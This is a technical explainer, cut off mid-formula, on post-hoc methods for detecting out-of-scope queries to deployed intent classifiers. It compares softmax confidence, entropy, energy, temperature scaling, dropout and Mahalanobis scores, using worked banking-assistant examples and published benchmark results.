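# Post-hoc out-of-scope detection for deployed text classifiers

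## Classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and queries outside it

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one label from a list that its developers fixed before training. Customer-service chatbots and voice assistants use such classifiers to decide what to do next. Each label, called an intent, stands for something the user wants, such as "pay bill", and triggers a matching action or reply. People also send these systems requests that no label covers. A closed-set classifier, which must give every query a label from its list, labels those requests too, so the user gets a response meant for a different request. Out-of-scope detection is the attempt to identify such queries before the system responds to them. Post-hoc methods do this without changing the trained classifier. They compute a score for each query, which is higher the less familiar the query looks, and send queries that score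 above a threshold to a fallback, which may be a clarifying question, a larger language model or a person.

Take a bank's assistant with four intents: "check balance", "pay bill", "transfer money" and "report lost card".

| Query | Kind | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "how much is in my checking account" | in-scope | "check balance" |
| "can I open a joint account with my sister" | near out-of-scope | fallback |
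| "how are my sports teams doing" | far out-of-scope | fallback |
| "yo whats left in the piggy bank til payday" | in-scope, unusual wording | "check balance" |

An out-of-scope query is near if it shares its topic with the labels, and far otherwise. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a banking system, for which a request for an unsupported banking service is near and a request for an online TV show is far. The distinction depends on the list of labels as much as on the query. A sports question would be far out-of-scope for a banking assistant but near for one that sells match tickets.

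### From query to probabilities

The classifier starts with an encoder, a neural network such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which learned general patterns of language by predicting missing words. The encoder turns the query into a representation, a list of numbers (768 of them in the models that Zhang and colleagues compared). After training, queries with the same label tend to have similar representations. A final layer multiplies the representation h by a grid of weights W, with one row per label, and adds an offset b. The result, Wh + b, is one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities over the K labels:

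p(label i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the checking-account query gets logits of 6 for "check balance", 2 for "transfer money", 1 for "pay bill" and 0 for "report lost card". Softmax gives "check balance" 97%. The sports query resembles none of the training queries, so its logits might all be low, say 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 in the same order. Softmax still gives "check balance" 74%.

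The division in the softmax formula removes information about how high the logits are overall. Subtracting 10 from every logit of the sports query leaves "check balance" at 74%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A query that matches every label badly can therefore produce the same probabilities as one that matches them all fairly well. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, with none reserved for "none of these". Even if all four logits were equal, each label would get 25% and the classifier would output one of them.

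Equal logits are rare, and the exponential in softmax magnifies small differences between logits. A gap of 1.5 between two logits makes one probability about 4.5 times the other. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

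Training does little to correct this, because it rewards the classifier for telling its own labels apart, and features that separate banking from sport do not help with that. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image model trained only on cars and trucks, which may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Softmax confidence is low only near the boundary between two labels, so an unfamiliar input stands out only if its representation lands closer to a boundary than most training examples do.

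Softmax confidence nevertheless works moderately well as a warning sign, although the argument above suggests that it should fail. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) studied why in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They found that the deeper layers of image classifiers act as a filter for the features that distinguish the training labels. Unfamiliar images mostly lack those features or have them in odd combinations, and their representations tend to be smaller in magnitude, which pulls the probabilities closer together. Most of the remaining failures came from unfamiliar images whose representations overlapped with those of the training data. The joint-account query could overlap in the same way, since it is full of banking vocabulary.

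### Novelty, ambiguity, error and style

"The classifier is unsure" can describe at least four situations, and an operator may want to catch only some of them.

Novelty is the case where no label fits, as with the joint account and the sports teams. This is what out-of-scope means.

A query is ambiguous when more than one label fits. "Move 200 to my credit card" could be "transfer money" or "pay bill", and a good classifier should split its probability between them, but the query is still in scope. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from unfamiliarity epistemic. Scores based on label probabilities do not reliably distinguish the two. Li and colleagues tested such scores on photographs from a classifier's own domain that showed several labelled objects, and on photographs of things outside the label list. Given one photograph of each kind, the scores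 ranked the outside one as more uncertain only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

In a misclassification, one of the available labels is right, but the classifier picks another. For example, a customer who writes "my purse got stolen, is my money still there" may get an account balance when the urgent matter is the stolen card. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution inputs (inputs drawn from a different source than the training data) as separate problems, though they used the same score for both.

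The piggy-bank query has a known meaning but unfamiliar wording. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) call this background shift. They use the term semantic shift when the meaning or the label is new, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is often harmless. They trained a sentiment classifier on short extracts from film reviews, and it was right 93.8% of the time on other such extracts and 94.4% of the time on reviews of businesses. A detector that flagged every business review would have correctly identified the change of source, but it would not have helped the operator. Background shift can also do harm, however, and a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another lost 22.6 points of accuracy when they moved it to a different collection of sentence pairs.

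How much these distinctions matter depends on the fallback. If a flagged query gets the reply "I can't help with that", flagging the credit-card query is a mistake, because the assistant could have helped after asking one question. If the flagged query goes to a more capable model, treating the cases alike does less harm. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) built on an intent classifier in a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day. They deliberately send potentially out-of-scope, ambiguous and misclassified queries to the same language model, which can correct the label or reject the query.

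### Post-hoc detection and its two alternatives

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) defines post-hoc methods as those that need no out-of-distribution training data and no change to the model's architecture. Most still need a pass over in-scope data to estimate a few statistics. Their practical appeal is easier maintenance. Zaera and colleagues chose a post-hoc method for their dialogue system because they could update the parts separately, without intensive retraining. A variant by Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection...*, places a gate in front of the intent classifier. The gate has its own small encoder, which they use without further training.

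One alternative is to retrain the classifier to make unfamiliar queries easier to separate. *AP-OOD* (2026) divides these methods into those that change how the encoder trains and those that use outlier exposure, which trains the model to give low-confidence predictions on foreign examples. Retraining can make the classifier worse at tasks it already handled well. When Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to an image classifier, detection improved on most of their tests for new kinds of object, but accuracy on familiar objects in altered images fell by more than 10%. A similar effect in the bank's classifier would make it more likely to stop the sports query but less likely to answer the piggy-bank one.

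The other alternative is to add an "other" label and train on examples of it, so that the classifier has K + 1 labels and needs no threshold, but these examples are hard to find. In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) used sentences from unrelated public datasets as examples of far queries. They also blended the representations of two queries with different labels to create artificial examples close to the known intents. When a quarter of the intents in a standard dataset were known, their classifier reached 88.4% overall accuracy, against 76.5% for the best threshold-based competitor. When three quarters were known, the lead was smaller, at 88.1% against 86.3%.

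Li and colleagues regard an extra label as the most natural repair for a classifier that cannot answer "none of these", but they show that it can fail on inputs unlike its training examples. They trained an image model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "other" examples. It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they look like cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A bank that trains an "other" label on last year's unsupported requests could have the same problem, because next year's will only partly resemble them. Post-hoc detection does not need such examples, but it is limited to the features the classifier has already learned.

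### Measuring detection

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000 queries, of which 100 are out-of-scope, and the threshold flags 105: 60 out-of-scope queries and 45 in-scope ones.

Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the threshold flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Out-of-scope precision is the share of flagged queries that are out of scope, here 60 of 105, or 57%. Some papers, including one by Xu and colleagues, combine the two into their harmonic mean, F1 (59% here). In-scope accuracy is the share of in-scope queries that end up with the right label. Zhang and colleagues count a flagged in-scope query as an error, so their in-scope accuracy falls as the threshold gets stricter.

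Unlike all of these, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the threshold is set. It is the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-scope query gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen in-scope one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC measures only the ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an average confidence of 91% on random noise but still an AUROC of 90% for telling noise from digits, because confidence on real digits was usually even higher.

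FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of out-of-scope queries accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-scope ones. The bank's threshold accepts 855 of the 900 in-scope queries (95%) and 40 of the 100 out-of-scope queries, so its FPR@95 is 40%.

That definition treats in-scope as the "positive" class, as Li and colleagues do. Other papers reverse it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats out-of-distribution as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of in-scope queries wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the out-of-scope ones. Arora and colleagues report the same quantity as FAR95. The two versions of FPR@95 measure different errors, so their values are not interchangeable. The choice of positive class also affects the area under the precision-recall curve, another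 common summary. In one newsgroup test by Hendrycks and Gimpel, the same scores on the same documents gave an area of 92% with familiar topics as the positive class and 45% with unfamiliar ones. AUROC stays the same when the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

### The first measurement on purpose-built queries

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues at Clinc, a company that builds dialogue systems, introduced the field's standard test in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). The dataset became known as CLINC150. None of the seven earlier datasets they compared it with contained out-of-scope queries.

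CLINC150 has 150 intents in ten domains, including banking and credit cards. It has 22,500 in-scope queries, with 100 per intent for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Paid crowd workers wrote the queries, some by rephrasing examples and some by responding to a described situation. Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries were written for one of the 150 intents by mistake and matched none of them. Workers wrote the rest in response to prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, and at most four queries were kept per prompt. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out-of-scope, so people who knew all 150 intents had to check them. One query that passed this check is "How are my sports teams doing". Of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries, 1,000 are reserved for testing.

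They then tried several classifiers with several ways of rejecting queries. BERT was the most accurate on in-scope queries:

| Method, with BERT | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the probability | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra label, 100 out-of-scope training queries | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra label, 250 out-of-scope training queries | 96.7% | 59.2% |

One classifier in the study was almost always right about in-scope queries but missed roughly half of the out-of-scope ones. The open-source toolkit Rasa, trained with an extra out-of-scope label and 250 examples of it, had the highest out-of-scope recall of any system, at 66%, but its in-scope accuracy was lower, at 90.9%.

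Larson and colleagues reported recall but not precision because a missed query produces a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only makes the user try again. That is reasonable for a chatbot with a canned fallback, but less so where each false alarm takes up staff time. The 52.3% also depends partly on how they set the threshold. They chose the value with the best validation score over all intents, counting out-of-scope as one more intent. Because the validation set held 3,000 in-scope queries and only 100 out-of-scope ones, the out-of-scope queries had little effect on the choice. A stricter threshold would presumably have caught more of them but reduced accuracy.

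Out-of-scope detection on CLINC150 has since improved greatly. Gulati and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.4% for softmax confidence and 98.2% for their best method, which caught 95% of out-of-scope queries while wrongly flagging 8.6% of in-scope ones. Xu and colleagues were still testing on the dataset in July 2026.

Such figures may not apply as well to a bank's assistant. Larson and colleagues describe their out-of-scope queries as often similar in topic to the in-scope ones, which is fair for an assistant that covers ten domains. "Create a contact labeled mom" is close to their intent for sending a text message, but it is far out-of-scope for an assistant that covers only banking. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the out-of-scope queries by hand and found four related to banking and none about credit cards. Requests like the one for a joint account, which are easier to mistake for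 a known intent, hardly appear.

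## Scores computed from the classifier's output

The unfamiliarity scores that need the least computation use the logits or softmax probabilities that the classifier has already computed for the query. Most take a few operations per label once the encoder has run, which adds very little computation even with 150 labels. Monte Carlo dropout is the exception, because it runs the classifier several times.

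Suppose the bank's assistant had only three intents, "pay bill", "transfer money" and "check balance", and produced the logits below for three queries. Each query's logits are listed in the same order as the intents. All logarithms are natural.

| Query | Logits | Top probability | Entropy | Distance to uniform | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pay my electricity bill" | 6, 1, 0 | 0.991 | 0.06 | 3.68 | 6.01 |
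| "play some jazz" | 2, −3, −4 | 0.991 | 0.06 | 3.68 | 2.01 |
| "move 200 to my credit card" | 6, 5.9, 0 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 2.68 | 6.65 |

Only the last column distinguishes the out-of-scope jazz request from the electricity bill. That column also makes the credit-card request, which is in scope but ambiguous, look like the most familiar of the three.

### Scores from the probabilities

Maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested, gives each query an unfamiliarity score of 1 − max p. A query that resembles one label's training examples should get nearly all its probability on that label, so its score should be low. In the example, the credit-card query scores 0.48 and the other two score 0.009, so a threshold of 0.2 flags the credit-card query and accepts the jazz query.

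This score ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. Entropy takes it into account:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

If the top label has 52% and one rival has 47%, the entropy is 0.74. If two rivals have 24% each, it is 1.03, close to the maximum for three labels, log 3 = 1.10. We would expect an even spread when no label fits, while two labels with similarly high probabilities suggest that the input is ambiguous.

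*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists several newer variants. One is collision entropy, −log Σ p_i², whose exponential can be read as an effective number of competing labels. This number is 2.0 for the credit-card query and 1.02 for the other two. Another variant, generalised entropy, also needs only the softmax probabilities. Ray and Srivastava (2026) say in *VOLTA* that it outperformed the leading post-hoc methods when it came out in 2023.

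Yilmaz and Toraman (2022), in *D2U*, started from the same observation about even spreads and measured how far the probabilities are from uniform, meaning 1/K for each of the K labels. They tried eight distances. The one that did best most often was cross-entropy, taken with the uniform distribution as the reference:

D = −(1/K) Σ log p_i

A small distance means an unfamiliar query, so the unfamiliarity score is −D.

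Some of the eight distances are older scores in another form. Entropy equals log K minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the probabilities from the uniform distribution, so it also measures distance to uniform. Euclidean distance, cosine distance, standard deviation and collision entropy all depend only on Σ p_i², so they rank queries identically. In Yilmaz and Toraman's results, the columns for Euclidean distance, cosine distance and standard deviation match to the last digit.

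Cross-entropy adds something because it gives every label equal weight, including labels with almost no probability. Entropy hardly changes when a label's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, but D rises. Substituting the softmax formula gives

D = log Σ exp(z_i) − mean(z)

so D measures how far the log-sum-exp lies above the average logit. Subtracting the average also cancels the overall height of the logits, which is why the jazz and the electricity bill tie at 3.68.

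### Energy

The energy score keeps that height:

E = −T log Σ exp(z_i / T)

T is a temperature, usually 1, in which case the energy is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits. The jazz query has an energy of −2.01, the electricity bill query −6.01 and the credit-card query −6.65, so a rule that flags energies above −4 flags only the jazz query. Some papers drop the minus sign, so in their scores, lower values indicate out-of-scope queries.

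Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020. Ray and Srivastava summarise the case for it by saying that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs and is less prone to overconfidence than softmax. The argument is that if we treat exp(z_i) as an unnormalised probability of seeing the query together with label i, summing over the labels gives an unnormalised probability of seeing the query at all.

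Ordinary training does not enforce that reading, however, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when every logit rises or falls by the same amount. The overall height of the logits is informative only as a by-product, for example because unfamiliar inputs tend to have smaller representations, as Pearce and colleagues found for images. A request for jazz is therefore not guaranteed to get low logits.

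*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) isolates the difference between energy, top probability and a third score, the largest logit on its own. If label j has the largest logit, then

exp(−E) = exp(z_j) + Σ exp(z_i), and 1 / p_j = 1 + Σ exp(z_i − z_j)

where both sums run over the other labels. Strong rivals therefore make a query look more familiar under energy and less familiar under top probability, while the largest logit ignores them. In that paper's image tests, energy worked best on one network (MobileNetV3) and the largest logit on another (Swin Transformer).

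Another weakness of energy is that a trained classifier may give some labels generally higher logits, even when the evidence for them in a particular query is no stronger. If "check balance" were such a label, its logit could raise the log-sum-exp of an unfamiliar query. *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct this by subtracting each label's average logit, estimated on in-distribution data, before computing the energy.

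Energy also requires the logits, because their overall level can't be recovered from the probabilities. This rules it out for hosted services that return only probabilities. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested one such service, Jev, which rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Rounding also causes trouble for the cross-entropy distance, because the logarithm of zero is infinite and, with 150 labels, most probabilities would round to zero. An operator would have to replace the zeros with some small number, and the choice of number would affect the ranking.

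### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities but never changes which label is most probable.

One use of temperature scaling is calibration, which means matching the classifier's confidence to its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90% of the queries to which it assigns 90% confidence. The operator picks the temperature that makes the correct labels of held-out queries most probable. Rafe and Das tried 120 temperatures between 0.2 and 20.

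The other use is detection, where the temperature is often far higher. Yilmaz and Toraman set it to 1,000. With more than two labels, raising the temperature can change how queries rank. At a temperature of 1, a query with logits (3, 0, 0) has a top probability of 0.91, and one with logits (8, 6, 0) has 0.88. At a temperature of 10, the values are 0.40 and 0.44, so the second query ranks higher.

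At very high temperatures the top probability is approximately

(1/K) × [1 + (z_max − mean(z)) / T]

and the ranking depends only on how far the largest logit lies above the average one. That is almost the cross-entropy distance to uniform, which has the log-sum-exp in place of the largest logit. The two scores should therefore perform much alike, and on most of the datasets below they do.

A temperature fitted for one list of labels may not work for another. Kev-9B, one of the open models that Rafe and Das tested, comes with a temperature of 2.30, which its developers fitted on questions with few options. On CLINC150's 150 intents, using this temperature raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 37.7 points, from 5.1 with no scaling. A bank that adds many intents to its assistant would need to fit the temperature again.

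### Repeated predictions with dropout

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and classifies the same query several times. If the predictions vary a lot, the training data presumably did not determine how to classify the query.

The simplest score is the variance of the predicted label's probability across the passes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a study of image classifiers, used 20 passes and instead computed the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose there are two labels, and one pass gives 90/10 and a second gives 10/90. The average is 50/50, the variance is 0.16 and the mutual information is 0.37. If both passes give 50/50, the average is the same but the variance and mutual information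 are zero. Dropout can therefore in principle distinguish an unfamiliar query from an ambiguous one, which no function of a single set of probabilities can do reliably.

*UAT-LITE* (2026) averages a BERT-type text classifier's logits over the forward passes, then applies softmax to the average. Averaging alone discards the disagreement between passes, which the variance would measure.

The compute that Monte Carlo dropout needs depends on where the dropout is. If it is only before the final layer, the encoder can run once and the extra passes add little compute. If it is throughout the encoder, as in BERT, 20 passes take about 20 times as much compute as one. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) describes a 2023 comparison on text classification in which Monte Carlo dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but a single softmax pass was competitive,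 and sometimes better, with much less compute.

The passes also share nearly all their weights, so they can all make the same confident mistake. Ray and Srivastava report earlier findings that ensembles of separately trained networks do significantly better than Monte Carlo dropout on out-of-distribution inputs. But an ensemble needs several training runs, so it is not an option when the deployed classifier has to stay as it is.

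### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

The final layer divides the space of representations into one region per label, with flat boundaries between regions. Training queries fill only a small part of each region, which extends indefinitely beyond them. Softmax confidence is low only near a boundary, so it can be high at any distance from the training queries.

If we ignore the offsets and the other labels, a representation h that gives "pay bill" a logit 1.5 higher than "transfer money" gives "pay bill" a probability of 82%. Doubling the length of h without changing its direction doubles the logit difference to 3 and raises the probability to 95%, and quadrupling the length raises it to 99.8%. The classifier therefore becomes more certain as the input moves further from anything it has learned about. Energy has the same problem, because a winning logit that is positive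 also grows with the length of h, which makes the query look more familiar.

Encoders such as BERT rescale their representations at every layer, so text classifiers are less exposed to vectors of extreme length. The vector for an unfamiliar query can still point in a direction that no training query's did and fall well inside one label's region. Yilmaz and Toraman cite evidence that overconfidence is less marked in transformers such as BERT. However, their own BERT classifier, trained on navigation and event requests, gave one intent a probability of almost 100% for a question about skating rinks in the South Pacific, which none of its intents covered. They acknowledge that distance to uniform works poorly when confidence is close to 100%, because the probabilities are then almost as far from uniform as they can be.

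Larger models have the same problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) gave four language models symptom descriptions that belonged to none of six classes, such as accounts of migraine. The probabilities from the models' logits had an entropy between 1.0 and 2.1 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for equal probabilities, so the models still gave some classes higher probabilities than others.

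Calibration matches a classifier's confidence to its accuracy on average over queries like the held-out ones. If those are all in scope, a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on them and still have any level of confidence on out-of-scope queries, such as requests for jazz. Out-of-scope queries have no correct label, so even 50% confidence is too high. A single temperature cannot fix this because it divides every query's logits by the same number.

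Rafe and Das tested Jev and Kev-9B on 600 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150. Jev was well calibrated on in-scope queries, with an average gap of 3.2 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 37.7 points for Kev-9B. Poor calibration did not harm Kev-9B's ranking of queries, as its AUROC was slightly higher than Jev's (93.3% against 92.1%). Rafe and Das set each model's threshold on held-out data to keep errors among accepted in-scope queries near 5%. At these thresholds, Jev accepted 92% of in-scope queries and 31% of out-of-scope ones, while Kev-9B accepted 61% and 1.5%.

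### Results on text

Yilmaz and Toraman compared the scores on six intent datasets, using BERT classifiers trained without out-of-scope data. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Dataset | Top probability | Temperature 1,000 | Entropy | Distance to uniform (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACID (insurance) | 90.9 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Banking | 94.9 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| CLINC150 | 95.3 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
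| HWU64 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
| SNIPS | 95.5 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| TOP (navigation) | 74.2 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 73.2 |

They report that distance to uniform beat all the baselines on every dataset, but this result uses the best of eight distances for each dataset, and the lead over the best baseline is only 0.1 to 0.6 points. They concede that choosing the distance this way may have favoured their method, since they did not tune the baselines. When cross-entropy is fixed in advance as the distance, the method does worse than entropy on HWU64 and worse than plain top probability on TOP.

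Small differences in AUROC can still matter to an operator. With thresholds that caught 90% of out-of-scope queries on the banking dataset, top probability wrongly flagged 13.3% of in-scope queries and the cross-entropy distance wrongly flagged 7.3%. However, this test was fairly easy because few of the out-of-scope queries concerned banking. Only CLINC150 and TOP came with their own out-of-scope queries, and the other four datasets, including banking, used those from CLINC150.

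In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) compared the energy score with top probability on classifiers that had only 5 or 10 training examples per intent. Energy had the higher average AUROC in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The exception was SNIPS with 5 examples. On the datasets with few intents, results varied by several points between random draws of the training examples, so only the lead on CLINC150 (95.0% against 94.1% with 5 examples) is clearly larger than that variation. Baran and colleagues also found that energy did better than top probability on new topics, but not on familiar labels in a new style.

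The choice of encoder seems to matter at least as much as the choice of formula. Rafe and Das (2026) used top probability throughout and reported an AUROC on CLINC150 of 97.5% for BERT and 98.9% for DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer and larger encoder. The DeBERTa figure is above the 98.2% that Gulati and colleagues reported for their best method, although the two studies used different samples of the dataset. The same pattern appears in image tests by Li and colleagues. On one set of unfamiliar images, the four output scores they tested gave an FPR@95 between 83% and 86% for a small network, and between 45% and 56% for a much larger network with different pretraining.

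An accurate classifier can also have probabilities that are useless for setting a threshold. Rafe and Das took the probabilities of Gemma-4-31B, a general language model, from the likelihood it assigned to each option. The model chose the right intent 94% of the time, but it put at least 0.999 on its top choice for 96% of the in-scope queries. With nearly all the values so close together, its threshold accepted 65.5% of out-of-scope queries. When the model wrote its probabilities in its reply instead, the threshold accepted 33%.

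Output scores may not work on every kind of text. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested whether such methods could detect toxic text as a departure from ordinary text. Energy had an AUROC of 51% to 59%, little better than guessing, while a score based on distances to neighbouring texts reached 77% to 84%. Detecting toxicity is a different problem from detecting a missing intent, but the result fits the idea that output scores detect only differences that affect the classifier's labels.

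Findings also differ on how stable these scores are. *CORE* (2026) found that scores based on logits were the most consistent family across network architectures. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) used a single network, a model that matches images with text, and varied the subject matter. The AUROC of top probability fell from 87.9% on photographs of nature to 29.9% on microscope images of tissue, and that of energy fell from 98.5% to 43.6%. An AUROC below 50% means that the score tends to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. The two findings are compatible, but the second is more worrying for an operator who chooses a score from published benchmarks. Such an operator would do well to check, on a few hundred labelled queries, that the chosen score tends to rate in-scope queries as more familiar than out-of-scope ones.

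### Better at novelty, worse at mistakes

An operator usually wants to catch both out-of-scope queries and in-scope queries that get the wrong label. Ray and Srivastava cite work by Xia and Bouganis showing that many methods that beat top probability at detecting novel inputs are worse than it at separating correct from incorrect predictions on familiar ones.

In the three-label example, a calibrated classifier has about a 48% chance of being wrong on the credit-card query, much higher than on the other in-scope query. Top probability flags the credit-card query, but energy ranks it as the safest of the three queries because two labels match it well and both add to the log-sum-exp. Switching from top probability to energy would stop the assistant from treating a request for jazz as a bill payment, but it would also let the assistant guess between paying a bill and transferring money on the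 credit-card query.

This may explain why top probability has been so hard to replace. Rafe and Das cite a 2022 study by Varshney and colleagues in which no method was consistently better at deciding when to withhold an answer across familiar, unfamiliar and deliberately difficult language tasks. Distance to uniform and entropy are closer to top probability than to energy here, since the credit-card query is also the most doubtful of the three by both measures.

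Energy therefore suits a fallback that can only turn the customer away. If the fallback can ask whether the customer meant a payment or a transfer, the operator has good reason to keep top probability, alone or in a combined score.

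## Scores computed from distances between representations

A query can fall well inside one label's region and still be far from every training query. Distance-based scores measure this distance by comparing the query's representation, which the encoder has already computed, with those of the training queries. The operator has to fit and store statistics from in-scope data and needs access to the internal representations, which a hosted service that returns only probabilities does not provide.

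### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance summarises each label c by the average representation of its training queries, μ_c. It also uses a covariance matrix S, which records how far representations spread around their own label's average in each direction, and which directions vary together:

S = (1/N) Σ (h_i − μ_c)(h_i − μ_c)ᵀ

The sum runs over all N training queries, and μ_c is the average for the label of query i. All labels share one matrix because a single label rarely has enough examples to estimate its own. The unfamiliarity score of a new query is its squared distance to the nearest average:

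d(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose representations had only two numbers, the two labels had averages at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the variance was 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (−2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the first average. Dividing the squared difference along each axis by that axis's variance gives squared distances of 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The squared distances to the second average are larger (9 and 20), so the points' scores are 1 and 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the first average, which is ordinary, and the second point is four standard deviations away, which is very unusual.

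| Point | Ordinary distance to nearest average | Top probability | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 88% | 0 | −0.5 |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | 98% | 1 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 88% | 16 | −0.5 |

The probabilities are those of an ideal classifier for two equally common labels with these bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. The classifier gives the same probabilities at (0, 2) as at (0, 0), because the second axis does not help to tell the labels apart. Mahalanobis distance does use that axis, so it can catch queries that no function of the probabilities could. But it is no larger at (2, 0), halfway between the labels, than at (−2, 0). An operator who also wants to catch ambiguous queries needs an output score too.

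The last column is a variant that Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021. It subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training queries together, which here has mean (2, 0) and variances of 8 and 0.25. Deviations along the second axis cancel out, so (0, 2) scores the same as a perfectly typical query. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) describe the variant as a way to improve the detection of near inputs. It may help because a real representation has hundreds of directions, and harmless variation in most of them can hide a small difference in the few that matter for the labels. However, the variant misses queries that are unusual only in the other directions.

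Another variant, Mahalanobis++, scales every representation to length 1 before fitting and scoring, which tends to make the data closer to Gaussian, as the distance assumes. Kim and Yoon build on it by adding the variance of a query's distances to all the averages. This variance is usually high for a familiar input, which is close to one average and about equally far from the rest, and lower for an unfamiliar input, which has no clear nearest label. Their method had the best results on two of three standard image benchmarks. The geometry behind it requires at least K − 1 dimensions for K labels, so 768 dimensions are more than enough for 150 intents. The evidence for both refinements comes only from images.

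The main evidence for text is an older paper, *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021). In it, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on more varied data, on three intent datasets. On CLINC150, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.4% and an FPR@95 of 7.3%, compared with 97.1% and 12.5% for top probability.

They also examined why the method worked. After training, the averages of the 150 intents were almost at right angles to one another and almost equal in length, and in-scope queries lay close to their own intent's average (a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction). In-scope queries therefore varied very little outside roughly 150 of the 768 dimensions. Out-of-scope queries deviated in the remaining dimensions, where dividing by a tiny variance turns a small deviation into a large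 distance. Ordinary Euclidean distance, without this correction, performed far worse.

However, the result depends on the encoder. The same study trained a convolutional network, an older and simpler type of encoder. On SNIPS, a dataset with seven intents, Mahalanobis distance on that network's representations had an AUROC of 87.1%, while the network's top class probability had an AUROC of 93.7%.

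### When there are few training queries

Estimating the covariance takes more data than estimating the averages. A covariance matrix computed from n queries can capture variation in at most n − 1 directions. With 12 intents and 5 examples of each, most of the 768 directions get an estimated variance of zero, and the matrix has no inverse. Software can substitute an approximate inverse, but the resulting distances are less reliable.

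Talur and colleagues checked whether the problem was the covariance or the poorly trained encoder. They trained RoBERTa on five examples per intent from ROSTD, one of the datasets that Podolskiy and colleagues used. AUROC was 85.0% when they computed the covariance from those 60 queries, and 98.9% when they kept the same encoder but used about 30,000 queries. Using 400 queries was enough for most of the gain. So even the poorly trained encoder separated in-scope from out-of-scope queries well.

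A new chatbot rarely has the extra queries. The remedy that Talur and colleagues recommend is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one:

S′ = (1 − α)S + αvI

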